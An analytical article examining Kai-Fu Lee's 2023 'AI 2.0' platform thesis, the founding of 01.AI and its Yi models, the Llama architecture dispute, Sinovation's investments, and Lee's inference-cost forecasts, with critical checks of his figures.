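# Kai-Fu Lee's "AI 2.0" thesis on generative AI platforms and applications

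## What Lee meant by "AI 2.0" in 2023

Kai-Fu Lee (born 1961) is a Taiwanese computer scientist and investor. He built an early speech-recognition system for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009, when he left to found the venture capital firm now known as Sinovation Ventures. "AI 2.0" is his name for the period of artificial intelligence that began with large language models, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. His claim was mainly commercial. He expected these models to become a platform, a shared technical base on which other firms build applications, as Windows was for the personal computer and Android for the smartphone. Within a week of setting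 out the idea in March 2023, he announced a company to pursue it, later named 01.AI.

### The talk of 14 March 2023

Lee presented the thesis at Sinovation's Beijing headquarters, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT. According to Sinovation Ventures' account of the talk, he began with the problems of AI 1.0, his name for the preceding era. AI 1.0 rested on deep learning, above all on convolutional neural networks, which recognise patterns in images. Machines came to beat people at some tasks in vision and language, but most industries that wanted to use them had to collect data and pay people to label it. A hospital, for example, would need thousands of scans marked as healthy or diseased to train a program to tell the two apart, and would need new labels and a new model for any other task. Lee called the resulting datasets and models "islands", and blamed them for most AI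 1.0 companies' heavy research spending and years of losses.

He also complained that AI 1.0 had nothing like Windows or Android. PC developers do not have to write code for every screen and printer, because Windows supplies it. Nobody supplied the parts that AI applications have in common, so each developer had to build almost everything from scratch.

Lee argued that a foundation model removes both the labelling cost and the islands. A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad, unlabelled data. Developers can then adapt it to many uses, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it briefly on examples of one task). Lee asked his audience to imagine an AI that reads the first nine chapters of a book, guesses the tenth, and compares its guess with the real one. After more than ten million books, the guesses become good. Nobody has to label anything, because the book already contains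 the answer. Real models guess one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, often part of a word). This training is called pretraining, and it is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. Lee said that models could also learn from images, speech, video, sensor readings and protein data, and that they would make predictions and decisions as well as generate content.

The contrast with AI 1.0 is slightly overstated, because AI 2.0 also relies on human labelling. Lee told the Economic Club of New York (2024) the following February that his side hired labellers to compare two model answers to a complex question and judge which was better and why. It sought people with the equivalent of good SAT scores. Developers still pay for labelling, but they now pay for most of it once, on the general model, and for much less on each new task. That saving is large enough to make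 a platform possible, though it was still uncertain whether outside firms would build on one, and on whose.

### Stages, sectors and timing

Lee expected applications to arrive in three stages. At first, people and AI work together: a user tells a word processor what sort of article they want, then checks and corrects the draft. Next comes partial automation of work where mistakes do little harm, such as placing online advertisements. Full automation comes last, in fields that tolerate no mistakes, and Lee's examples were the AI doctor and the AI teacher. The order depends more on how much harm an error would do than on how difficult the task is. TechNode, reporting on the same talk, described a different middle stage, in which AI assists in demanding fields such as automatic trading and language teaching.

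Lee described how AI would change six sectors. In e-commerce and advertising, it would tailor advertisements to each viewer, test them in real time and include news from a few minutes earlier. In film and entertainment, it would shape programmes to popular taste. Search engines would answer questions instead of listing links. In games and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), AI would make content cheaper and give players companions to chat with. Financial firms would produce news and market research faster, with people still checking the facts. In medicine, AI would compile a patient's records and test results to help the doctor, and would speed up drug development.

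Search doesn't fit this scheme well. Lee listed it among the error-tolerant uses that AI would soon automate, but when he discussed search specifically, he said that people expect precise results and that the technology still needed a lot of progress.

The list rested on a claim about cost. Both TechNode and China Daily's *ChatGPT fever sparks plans for better alternatives in China* (2023) reported that Lee expected AI 2.0 to eventually reduce costs to almost zero. Neither specified which costs, but he most likely meant the cost of producing text, pictures and game content.

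According to Sinovation's account of the March talk, productivity applications were on the verge of a *jingpen*, the Chinese word for an oil well blowout. Lee spoke again on 28 May, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. Pandaily's *"AI First" Applications are the Favorites of the Future, Says Kai-Fu Lee* (2023) reported that he admitted practical use cases were unlikely to appear in the next three to five years. At face value, this reverses the March forecast.

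It is weak evidence for a reversal, though. The sentence is Pandaily's English paraphrase, not a quotation, and it conflicts with the rest of the same report, in which Lee argues that even imperfect models could be worth trillions and describes children creating a game in seconds by typing what they want to play. The quotation right after the paraphrase is about China's late start, its shortage of computing power and its lack of experience with large models. Lee may have meant the time China needed to catch up, or the uses that tolerate no errors, but only his Chinese wording could settle the question.

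### Ten times what?

The best-known part of the thesis is the multiple of ten that Lee used to compare AI with earlier technologies. In March 2023, TechNode reported that he saw opportunities for companies ten times bigger than those of the mobile internet. In May, Pandaily reported that he called large models the largest platform ever, ten times more significant than Windows and Android. Sinovation Ventures (2023), introducing 01.AI in July, again used the mobile internet as the comparison, putting the platform opportunity at ten times its size. In New York in February 2024, Lee said AI was "ten times bigger than everything that's happened in the past". The multiple stayed at ten even though what he compared AI with changed, which suggests it was a figure of speech more than an estimate.

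Lee did not name a quantity in any of these statements, but he gave a reason in the New York talk. He said the PC revolution put a computer on every desk, the mobile revolution made computing available anywhere on a device that can identify and locate its user, and AI puts "super intelligence" into every app. He thought the tenfold difference "should be self-evident". He also endorsed a claim by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that the value of generative AI lies somewhere between that of all software and that of all human endeavour, a range wide enough to include almost any outcome. When he mentioned trillions in May, he gave no currency or date.

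At least four quantities could stand behind the claim, and they need not agree.

- Users. Several billion people already had the mobile internet in 2023, so no platform can reach ten times as many. Lee's own chart in New York showed speed of adoption: nine months for TikTok to reach 100 million users, six for Character.ai (an app for chatting with invented personalities) and two for ChatGPT. He added a forecast that anyone can check, that within two years no mobile app without AI would remain among the ten or twenty most used.
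- Revenue. This is countable, provided someone first decides whether an old product with AI added to it belongs in the total.
- Company value. Investors can be enthusiastic about firms that lose money. Sinovation counted ten AI 1.0 "unicorns" (private companies worth at least a billion dollars) among those it had backed, in the same account in which Lee said that AI 1.0 had not really succeeded commercially.
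- Productivity. This is closest to what Lee said about work, and the slowest to show in statistics. In Xu, Cheng, Chen and colleagues' *人民日报专访李开复* (2025), an interview for the *People's Daily*, he said that AI could make a lawyer or an accountant five to ten times more productive. How much a whole firm or economy would gain from that is another matter.

### The AI-first test

Lee's advice on what to build was more precise. He used "AI-first application" to mean a product that could not exist without a large AI model. In May 2023 he drew the rule from the winners of the mobile internet in China: Meituan (food delivery and other local services), Didi (ride-hailing) and Douyin (the Chinese sister app of TikTok). Didi is the clearest case, because it could not match drivers with passengers unless both carried devices that report their location. In New York he turned the rule into a test. Uber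 would stop working without mobility, whereas Yahoo worked on a phone or a PC. An AI-first app should likewise stop working if the AI is removed.

Many products fail this test. Lee's example was Microsoft's Copilot, which adds a language model to Word, Excel and the other Office programs. He described this as gluing AI onto an existing app. Yet TechNode reported that in March 2023 he had said he would transform the Office tools first if he were Microsoft, days before Microsoft announced that it was doing so. The two positions are compatible if the right move depends on the company. Lee argued that a large firm will add a new technology to its best-selling product but avoid building anything that might kill that product, as Kodak did when it shelved its digital camera, and that this leaves an opening for newcomers. He was still giving start-ups this advice in a February 2026 dialogue reported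 by Fudan University, though by then he conceded that consumer software in China offered fewer openings than expected.

The test is weaker than it looks as a way of picking winners. Lee's three Chinese examples were famous successes by 2023, but many apps that depended on the phone just as much had failed. Meituan began in 2010 as a group-buying website, so it would have failed a strict version of the test at the start. Passing the test also does not show who will keep the profit, because an application that cannot run without a model has to keep paying for one.

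### Is a model a platform like Windows?

Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University made the same comparison at the Summer Davos meeting in June 2023. He said he considered GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, an operating system for AI, with specialised models for each industry built on top. The comparison is fair in that many applications do share one expensive component, but it is less convincing as a description of what made Windows and Android so valuable to their owners.

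A program written for Windows calls Windows functions and normally won't run elsewhere without rewriting, which gives people who own such programs a reason to stay with Windows. Most applications reach a language model through an interface that takes in text and returns text, so a developer can often switch to a rival's model with small changes and a round of testing. Windows also came installed on new PCs, and Android phones came with an app store, so both helped developers reach customers in a way that access to a model does not. A Windows program could behave the same way for years on its user's own machine, with no charge each time it ran. A company that hosts a model can alter it, after which the same instruction may produce a different answer. The company also charges for inference, the running of a trained model to answer a request, usually per million tokens. In *李开复:在AGI进阶之路上,轻量化模型是解锁未来创新的关键*,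 an essay for *Wired*'s issue on trends for 2025, Lee complained that expensive inference was eroding generative AI's potential for innovation.

Lee had foreseen some of this trouble. When Sinovation Ventures introduced 01.AI, it warned that foreign technology might at any time be shut down, start to carry high fees or be closed to a region. Oddly, the warning was about open-source technology. It fits closed and hosted models much better, because the publisher of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, cannot switch off a copy that a developer has already downloaded. In New York, Lee applied the concern to closed models, saying that with one or two top ones "everybody becomes beholden" to them. But a leading model gives its owner this power only while it is clearly ahead, whereas Windows could keep its developers even against an equally good rival.

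By March 2025 Lee had narrowed the analogy. In an interview with Bloomberg, which his company 01.AI summarised in *彭博社对话李开复* (2025), he said that AI still had no "Windows operating system". He compared the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to the Windows kernel, the core of the system, which is of little use without the rest. For him, the rest meant tools that connect a model to a company's documents and let it build applications. 01.AI was selling those tools, so he had a reason to say they were missing. Still, he was conceding that the platform he had foreseen two years earlier did not yet exist.

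### The risks he conceded, and what he wanted from the law

One of the drawbacks Lee listed in March 2023 was that rising training costs would give rich technology firms a monopoly advantage, and start-ups and universities would struggle to build competitive models. Six days later, however, he announced his own start-up. By July, Sinovation was describing the idea that only giants could afford to take part as mistaken or limited, and arguing that a focused start-up had a better chance of leading, as OpenAI had done.

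Lee said that models cannot store all the world's data, so they compress what they read into abstractions, which sometimes leads them to produce false answers that sound confident, known as hallucinations. In May he added that the ability to reason comes from the same process, so reducing errors to nearly zero might damage it. He suggested warnings, corrections and smaller models for particular fields. His assurance in New York that hallucination "will get fixed over time" is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

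Lee also worried about manipulation. He thought a scandal like the one involving Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data in political campaigns, would do more harm in the AI 2.0 era.

Lee's tone on employment has varied more than his forecast. In March 2023 he expected repetitive work to disappear, including a high proportion of white-collar jobs, and Caixin's *Prepare Now for the Impact of Artificial Intelligence, AI Pioneer Urges* (2023) reported a similar prediction about manual labour that May. In New York he described an unnamed Chinese games company that had gone from 1,300 people to 800 in a month by generating its images with AI. He said society was "definitely not ready" because old jobs would vanish faster than new ones appeared. A year later he was calmer, telling Xu and colleagues that the world already had tens of millions of data labellers and that AI would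 create ten times as many new jobs within five years. He had used a multiple of ten before, and again he did not show how he derived it.

Lee also said in March 2023 that AI 2.0 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. He said it could not fully copy creativity, strategic thinking, common sense across fields, self-awareness, empathy or love. In 2018, according to TIME's *Kai-Fu Lee*, he had written that AGI was decades away; in the 2025 interview he hoped for it within ten years. Speaking at Peking University in August 2026, he said AI had the upper hand in every field that involves data, and he gave a shorter list of where human value increasingly lay: intuition, emotional connection and dealings between people.

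Lee's first recommendation to governments, in New York, was to apply the laws they already had, such as those against fraud and false advertising. He had no faith in voluntary self-regulation because he thought greed would lead companies to rationalise what they did, but he supported self-regulation that a government requires and measures, with consequences for failure. He said he would favour a six-month pause in AI development if anyone could implement and detect it, but he thought nobody could because the chips and other resources for training large models were beyond control. Yet a moment later he said American limits on exports of advanced chips led to higher prices, longer schedules and perhaps a model short of the very best, which sounds like partial control.

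In 2025 Lee still called the spread of AI unstoppable, and he added that slowing it would be a mistake. He told Xu and colleagues that the law should severely punish specific harmful acts, as it does similar crimes committed without AI, but should not slow the technology in general, because that would make a country less competitive. Such punishment might well deter someone who makes deepfakes (faked images or videos of real people). It would do much less to prevent the gravest danger Lee had named in New York, the use of AI to invent a biological weapon, because the deaths would come before any trial.

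## Founding 01.AI and redirecting Sinovation's investments

In his March 2023 talk, Lee also announced that Sinovation Ventures would look to invest in three categories of companies. Applications included AI assistants for particular industries, products for the metaverse, and rewritten versions of existing tools for search, writing and advertising. Platforms would help other companies build and sell such applications faster. Infrastructure meant chips for training very large models, and software to make the training quicker, cheaper or simpler.

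These categories cover almost the whole AI industry. Sinovation's method was more distinctive, because it creates some companies itself as well as buying shares in young ones. It finds a scientist or an executive, helps assemble a team and a business plan, and provides early funding. It had created six AI companies this way before Lee decided to lead the seventh.

### From Project AI 2.0 to 01.AI

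Lee announced "Project AI 2.0" on the messaging service WeChat. Lv (2023) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee Sets Up New Venture to Drive AI 2.0 Beyond ChatGPT* on 20 March that money and computing power were gradually becoming available, and that Lee was recruiting specialists in language models and distributed computing from around the world. The plan was for Lee to lead the team at first and then find another chief executive. Two years later, 01.AI still called Lee its chief executive in *彭博社对话李开复*.

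The company launched as 01.AI in early July 2023. Its Chinese name, Lingyi Wanwu, means roughly "zero, one, everything". By then it had several dozen core staff, and its founding team included former vice-presidents of Alibaba and Baidu and a former head of algorithms at Didi and Baidu. TMTPost's *Chinese Tech Guru Kai-Fu Lee Unveils AI Large Model Company* (2023) reported that Ma Jie, who had run Baidu's metaverse product, held 99% of the registered Beijing company, although he was not its chief executive. A Sinovation subsidiary held the other 1%. Lee was dividing his time between 01.AI and his funds. The ownership record covers one legal entity before any large outside investment, so it is a poor guide to how Lee, Sinovation and later investors eventually divided ownership of the business.

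In its first three months, the team had begun internal tests of a model with roughly ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It was building a cluster of several thousand graphics processors (GPUs) to reach 30 to 70 billion parameters. Sinovation Ventures described three levels of model, with most Chinese companies on the lowest. These companies had to reach the size at which new abilities "emerge" before they could catch up with the world's leaders.

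01.AI also planned to build tools for outside developers and a "super app" that people would open first and use to reach other services. It would then own both the platform and the most important application on it. Microsoft did something similar with Windows and Office, but it already controlled the platform when Office became dominant. 01.AI had to build its platform and app at the same time, and any developer it attracted would have had to wonder whether the super app would compete with them.

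### Why Lee wanted a self-trained model

Lee's bluntest reason for not building on somebody else's model was quality. In July 2023 he argued that open-source and small models could never match the ones that large foreign companies trained for themselves. He said many open models advertised as close to ChatGPT could manage a simple conversation, but their size and structure limited them on long texts and reasoning. That was a fair complaint in mid-2023, but it would hold only until somebody published a strong enough model, and 01.AI itself adopted DeepSeek's in 2025.

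He also argued that a firm relying on another company's model sees the results without understanding the process. The other company sets the limits of what the firm can do, and the firm soon reaches those limits when customers want more varied work. I think this is his best argument, but its strength depends on the product.

A team that pretrains its own model learns which data helped and which experiments failed. Downloading another team's weights doesn't provide that knowledge. A company building a new kind of assistant may need it, but one that summarises contracts probably doesn't.

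Lee's remaining reasons were the risk of losing access to foreign technology and the need for a model that suited Chinese language, habits and law. These are good reasons to have some strong Chinese models, but they don't show that 01.AI had to train one, particularly as Sinovation itself described the Chinese market as a "war of a hundred models". 01.AI also planned to open-source versions of its own models, which would make the firms that built on them dependent in the way Lee was warning about.

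To show how far behind China was, Sinovation cited investment figures from the data firm Preqin. It said American AI investment totaled $23.25 billion from 2020 to June 2023, 3.6 times China's, and $26.6 billion in the first half of 2023 alone, 6.6 times China's $4 billion. At least one of the two American totals must be wrong, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. If the American total was $232.5 billion, the ratio of 3.6 implies about $65 billion for China. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) gives $51.9 billion of Chinese AI venture deals for 2020 to 2022 and $7.8 billion for 2023. Counting half of the 2023 figure gives about $56 billion over the same three and a half years. The two firms may count deals differently, but $56 billion is much closer to $65 billion than to the $6.5 billion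 implied by the printed total. So the ratios may be correct even though the total is wrong. PitchBook's data also show that Lee was raising money in the weakest year for Chinese AI venture investment since 2016.

### Yi-34B

01.AI released its first models in November 2023, with 6 billion and 34 billion parameters. It chose the larger size so that a compressed version would run on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to its technical paper, *Yi* (2024). It trained both models on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, although about one trillion would have been the most efficient use of computing power for the larger model. The extra training raised the initial cost but produced a stronger model without making inference more expensive.

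The engineers put most of their effort into the data. They filtered web pages for quality, coherence and safety, removed duplicates, and reduced the share of advertisements. They turned the base model into a chatbot using fewer than 10,000 example dialogues, which they wrote and checked themselves. This small number supports Lee's claim about savings on labelling.

The paper compares the base model with its rivals on standard tests, scored out of 100:

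| Test | Yi-34B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects, in English) | 76.3 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 83.0 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 81.4 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 69.9 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 54.3 | 64.9 | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Mathematics (average of two tests) | 40.8 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 66.1 |
| Programming (average of two tests) | 32.1 | 38.4 | 54.8 | 65.3 |

Yi-34B beat Meta's Llama 2, a model twice its size, on knowledge tests and even beat GPT-4 on Chinese exams, but it was well behind GPT-3.5 in reasoning and programming. 01.AI said it had left much mathematics and code out of pretraining, intending to add them later. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the chat version scored 1110 in December 2023, against 1117 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1243 for GPT-4 Turbo. All these models are now obsolete, but these results were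 a strong start for a company less than a year old.

TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023) reported that 01.AI was valued at $1 billion after a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud unit. Alibaba was training its own Qwen models, so 01.AI's leading backer was also one of the large companies it hoped to outcompete.

Lee described this progress less carefully. According to *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming* (Hetzner, 2024), he believed that 01.AI had cut the gap with American companies such as OpenAI from eight years to under twelve months in a single year. A case can be made for the twelve-month figure, since Yi-34B roughly matched the model behind the original ChatGPT a year after ChatGPT's release. The eight-year figure is harder to believe, because in July 2023 Sinovation had estimated that China was perhaps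 a few years behind.

### The Llama dispute

Soon after the release, a developer posting as ehartford on the model-sharing site Hugging Face pointed out that Yi used exactly Llama's architecture, the arrangement of a model's layers and calculations. The only difference, the developer wrote, was that 01.AI had renamed two tensors, the named arrays of numbers that fill the architecture. The developer praised the model and asked 01.AI to restore the usual names so that software written for Llama would work with Yi.

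01.AI gave several explanations. It told Chinese outlets that its design followed GPT's proven structure. On Hugging Face, its open-source director, Richard Lin, apologised and said that engineers had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to restore the original names. The company also said, in a statement reported in South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, that it had changed the names to test the model fully and had not meant to hide its source. These accounts can all be true, but in none of them did the company make clear why the experiments needed new names.

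Others in the Hugging Face discussion argued that Llama's licence covered Meta's code as well as its trained weights, so adopting the same format might bring Yi under Meta's terms. A participant who had worked on Hugging Face's own version of the code replied that the Llama licence did not apply to that version.

The dispute revived in February 2024, when the New York Times reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, answered that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. Google researchers, a Chinese company and others had invented and published the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original 2017 Transformer, the design underlying modern language models. Meta had released neither its training data nor the code it used to train Llama from scratch, so 01.AI had to assemble its own data and training system.

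EleutherAI is right that two companies can use the same architecture and train entirely separate models. But a shared architecture doesn't prove that 01.AI trained its model independently. The evidence for that is the company's detailed description of its data and training, along with a new tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) whose vocabulary was twice the size of Llama's. This is good evidence, though much of it comes from 01.AI itself. It is fair to criticize the company for not clearly acknowledging Llama on the day of release, though its later paper does say that its code was based on Llama's implementation.

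The episode also bears on Lee's comparison with Windows. Developers had built so many tools around Llama that a rival benefited from copying its names, a smaller version of the advantage Windows had. But changing two names made much of that software work with Yi, so setting the standard gave Meta little power over the people who used it.

### What else Sinovation backed

Little public information is available about Sinovation's AI 2.0 investments. In September, Sinovation Ventures (2023) claimed to have incubated or invested in more than ten AI 2.0 companies since 2019, but named only four: 01.AI, Langboat, Luchen and Mangzhong Planet. It gave no investment amounts and did not describe Mangzhong Planet's business.

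Sinovation bet on large models before ChatGPT appeared by investing in Langboat and Luchen. Zhou Ming, Sinovation's chief scientist, founded Langboat in 2021 to train language models and sell search, translation and writing tools that use them. Sinovation Ventures led Langboat's first two funding rounds and joined a third, worth nearly 100 million yuan. Lee was already predicting that self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels, would make machines better than humans at understanding language.

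Luchen makes Colossal-AI, software for training and running large models more cheaply. Sinovation Ventures helped bring its founder, You Yang, back to China to start the company. Sinovation Ventures (2022) announced that Luchen had raised $6 million in two rounds. These two investments are better evidence of foresight than Lee's 2023 statements.

Sinovation first invested in Fourth Paradigm in 2015, when the company had one customer for its decision-making software. Fourth Paradigm built its business on AI 1.0 and later released a large language model. Sinovation called it an AI 2.0 company when announcing its stock-market listing. AInnovation, which sells AI to manufacturers, followed a similar path. The day after Lee's March 2023 talk, it signed an agreement with Langboat, and Sinovation Ventures presented the agreement as a step into AI 2.0. Lee chaired AInnovation, and Sinovation had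 incubated both companies. The agreement was not a new investment, though the two companies may well have improved their products by working together.

For later years, the best public record of Sinovation Ventures' deals is the news on its website. The firm does not label the deals AI 2.0 there, so the categories below are partly a matter of judgement.

| Company | Closest category | Sinovation's involvement | New or relabelled |
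|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | Platform, with its own applications | Incubated in 2023 | New |
| Langboat | Platform and applications | Incubated in 2021 | Large-model bet made before the talk |
| Luchen | Infrastructure | Seed investor from 2021 | Large-model bet made before the talk |
| Fourth Paradigm | Platform for business decisions | Investor since 2015 | Relabelled |
| AInnovation | Applications for manufacturing | Incubated in the AI 1.0 era | Relabelled |
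| Youlu Robotics (有鹿机器人) | Applications: robots | Funding news in May 2024 | Date of first investment unclear |
| Tanwei Xinlian (探微芯联) | Infrastructure: links between AI chips | First-round news in February 2025 | Apparently new |
| Weilaishi (未来式智能) | Applications: AI agents for businesses | First-round news in March 2025 | Apparently new |

The same news page featured a forklift maker, a biotechnology company and a firm that electrifies ports. By 2026 Sinovation Ventures managed over $3 billion and had backed more than 500 companies. AI 2.0 changed how Lee spent his time and how the firm presented itself, but too few deals are known to show that it redirected most of the firm's investment money.

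### Should investors fund model start-ups at all?

Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu) is a managing director of GSR Ventures and was an early investor in Didi. He publicly refused to back Chinese model developers in March 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capital veteran Allen Zhu questions humanoid robots' commercial value*. In the newspaper's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms’ AI*, he said he believed in applications that could make money immediately, and attributed other investors' bets on model companies to a fear of missing out. He called the founders of two leading model start-ups excellent technologists, but said they had not made clear to him how they would make money from their models.

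Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, made the related complaint that China had too many models and too few applications using them. More than 200 Chinese models were on the market by then. Baidu had trained one of the largest, so Li had an interest in seeing fewer competing models.

Zhou Ming of Langboat, a Sinovation portfolio company, had given a similar warning in April 2023, weeks after Lee announced Project AI 2.0. He told China Daily that Chinese start-ups should not chase large models and burn money. He recommended spending several tens of millions of yuan on a model and then tailoring services to customers in a niche.

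Lee had given his main answer in July 2023, before Zhu spoke. He argued that the market was big enough for giants and start-ups to compete in models, infrastructure and applications, and that a good Chinese model would set off a wave of applications. By March 2024 he had moved somewhat closer to the critics' view. He told a Fortune conference in Hong Kong that too many model companies were run by researchers who cared only about making a great model, and that this "science fair phase" had to end. He said investors would soon ask about revenue and when a company would break even. Hetzner reported that Lee wanted 01.AI to imitate Huawei, which had become a leader in 5G equipment by concentrating on one little-known advance in coding theory.

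Lee and Zhu agreed that a start-up must earn money but disagreed about whether it could do so while paying to train its own model. Lee needed the model to give 01.AI's products an advantage that rivals could not get by renting or downloading another model, and he needed that advantage to last long enough to recover the training cost. A high test score did not show that the model provided such an advantage or that the advantage would last.

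Lee also had a large stake in the market he was forecasting. He ran 01.AI, chaired Sinovation and AInnovation, and needed investors and engineers to believe in the opportunity. The July 2023 launch announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. He put his name and time into the company, which suggests that he meant what he said but doesn't support his tenfold multiple. Zhu had an interest too, since companies that build applications gain when model developers undercut one another's prices.

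In TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"*, Zhu later called it a waste of resources for start-ups to train foundation models and told them to use open ones such as DeepSeek's. But he also said that AI applications had no built-in protection from competitors, and that their founders would have to find it somewhere other than in the AI.

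## The forecasts of cheap inference and an application boom

On 13 May 2024, at the launch of 01.AI's closed model Yi-Large, Lee explained more exactly how a model company could make money. Start-ups traditionally look for product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want. Lee argued that AI companies needed something harder, which he called technology-cost product-market fit (TC-PMF). Under TC-PMF, a product has to satisfy its users with a model the business can afford to run. Pandaily's *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’* reported his argument.

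A mobile app can add a user at almost no cost, but an AI application incurs computing costs every time someone uses it, so its costs grow with use. A stronger model lets the product do more, but it may cost more than the users bring in. About a week after the launch, in a press interview published by Wenxuecity, Lee compared capability and cost to the two sides of a seesaw. He thought a small model could handle simple uses such as customer service, while scientific discovery would justify the largest models.

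Lee gave no formula, but his rule amounts to this comparison:

R > n × k × p + c

R is the monthly revenue from one user, n the number of requests that user makes, k the number of tokens per request, p the price per token, and c all other costs, including the cost of attracting the user. Lee called inference cost a "moving target" because he expected it to fall tenfold a year, or a hundredfold in two years. The rule therefore depends on timing. In KrASIA's November 2024 interview, *Kai-Fu Lee on AI’s next frontier*, he warned that a company could go out of business by launching too early and miss its chance by launching too late.

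### From 75 cents to four cents

Lee's worked example was AI search. In the English original of his *Wired* essay, he put the cost of one search with OpenAI's best model at about $0.75 in May 2023 and $0.04 a year later, a roughly nineteenfold fall. An ordinary Google search cost well under $0.01, and a further tenfold fall would bring the cost of an AI search to $0.004. The essay is inconsistent about whether the tenfold rate was a forecast. In the English text, Lee describes costs as already falling at that rate, just after announcing a new law of inference that is "around the corner", while in the Chinese version the rate is a prediction.

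The 75 cents probably comes from the price Lee gave KrASIA for GPT-4, $75 per million tokens, which would mean about 10,000 tokens per search. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI prices, lists GPT-4 at $37.50 because it uses the version that accepts the shortest input. Lee's choice is fair, since the cheaper version could handle only about 8,000 tokens, too few for such a search. His second figure, four cents, is less reliable. At 10,000 tokens per search, OpenAI's May 2024 price of $7.50 gives 7.5 cents. Four cents fits the price of about $4.40 that OpenAI introduced in August. The fall over that year was therefore probably close to tenfold, which is closer to Lee's rule than the fall his own figures imply.

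The same rate may explain why he chose 2025 as the turning point. With a tenfold drop each year, 75 cents falls to one cent in log₁₀(75), or about 1.9, years, which is spring 2025 if counted from May 2023.

Lee's own test, TC-PMF, compares cost with revenue, so matching Google's cost is not enough to pass it. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and makes 300 searches. Those searches cost $225 at the 2023 price, $12 at the 2024 price and $1.20 after another tenfold fall. The subscription becomes profitable between the last two prices. A company would still lose money at all three prices on a free user who makes the same number of searches and brings in $1 of advertising.

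### Yi-Lightning

01.AI tried to lower inference costs faster than the rest of the market. It released its Yi-Lightning model on 16 October 2024, and the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes how its engineers made the model cheaper to run. Yi-Lightning is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so most of the model is idle at any moment. The engineers divided the experts into smaller ones to allow more combinations, but stopped when further division slowed training too much. They also penalised uneven use of the experts during training, because an overloaded chip holds up the others. They found that strict balance between individual experts was too restrictive, so they applied most of this penalty to groups of experts.

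The second saving is in memory. As a language model writes, it stores calculations about every earlier token in a key-value cache, which fills expensive GPU memory on long texts. In Yi-Lightning, three out of four layers use only a window of recent tokens. The fourth uses all earlier tokens, and consecutive layers of this full type share one cache. 01.AI reports that this design reduces cache memory by up to 82.8%. A window of 4,096 tokens would give that figure at the model's maximum input of about 65,000 tokens, because the full layers would need 12.5% of the original memory (a quarter, halved by sharing) and the others 4.7% (three quarters of a sixteenth). On a short question that fits inside the window, the same design would save only 12.5%.

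Other improvements came from the software that runs the model. 01.AI kept its GPUs busy 95% of the time under heavy load, compared with a typical figure below 70%, and used 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and computation than longer ones.

Yi-Lightning entered Chatbot Arena in sixth place, with 1287 points to 1285 for the May version of GPT-4o. Yi-Large had ranked seventh in May. A two-point lead means voters would prefer Yi-Lightning about 50.3% of the time, so the two models were level. On a standard programming test, Yi-Lightning scored 83.5 and GPT-4o scored 90.5. 01.AI acknowledged that its model did better with voters than on academic tests, and attributed this to its focus on practical use. Lee concluded that 01.AI was only five months behind OpenAI, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). Five months was the age of the GPT-4o version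 that Yi-Lightning had matched, and OpenAI had since released o1, which reasons at length before answering.

The price was 0.99 yuan, or about $0.14, per million tokens. Five months earlier, in May, Lee had refused to match rivals' price cuts for Yi-Large, a weaker model. He compared it to a Tesla, whose maker need not match the prices of cheaper cars, and asked whether demanding customers would care about the difference between a dozen yuan and a few. He said the new price still left a small profit. That is plausible, since Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* quotes him putting the cost of inference at 10 cents per million tokens. At that cost, the 10,000-token search comes to a tenth of a cent, the figure his essay gives for BeaGo, an AI search app.

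Lee also told KrASIA that Yi-Lightning was 500 times cheaper than GPT-4 at its launch. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the price of the more expensive version of GPT-4. By Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, Yi-Lightning was about 270 times cheaper.

### What the $3 million covers

Lee said that pretraining Yi-Lightning took a month and a half on 2,000 GPUs and cost a little over $3 million. Tom's Hardware disputed the figures, arguing that 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $6 million. They would actually cost $60 million, but that is the price of buying the chips, and Lee was describing the cost of using them for one pretraining run.

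At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, $3 million pays for 2,000 GPUs for 750 hours, or about a month. Renting them for a month and a half would cost $4.3 million. At the launch, Lee also gave a range of $3 million to $4 million per training run, so his claim is reasonable for a company that pays slightly less for its chips.

Lee's $3 million figure, however, leaves out salaries, failed experiments, smaller trial models and data collection. It also leaves out the training that followed, in which 01.AI used 1.6 million example answers, far more than the 10,000 or fewer used for its first chatbot. Other "advanced models" wrote some of those answers, so 01.AI benefited from training that others had already paid for. Lee liked to contrast his figure with the $80 million to $100 million that OpenAI spent on GPT-4, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4 about two years earlier and had no comparable model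 to learn from.

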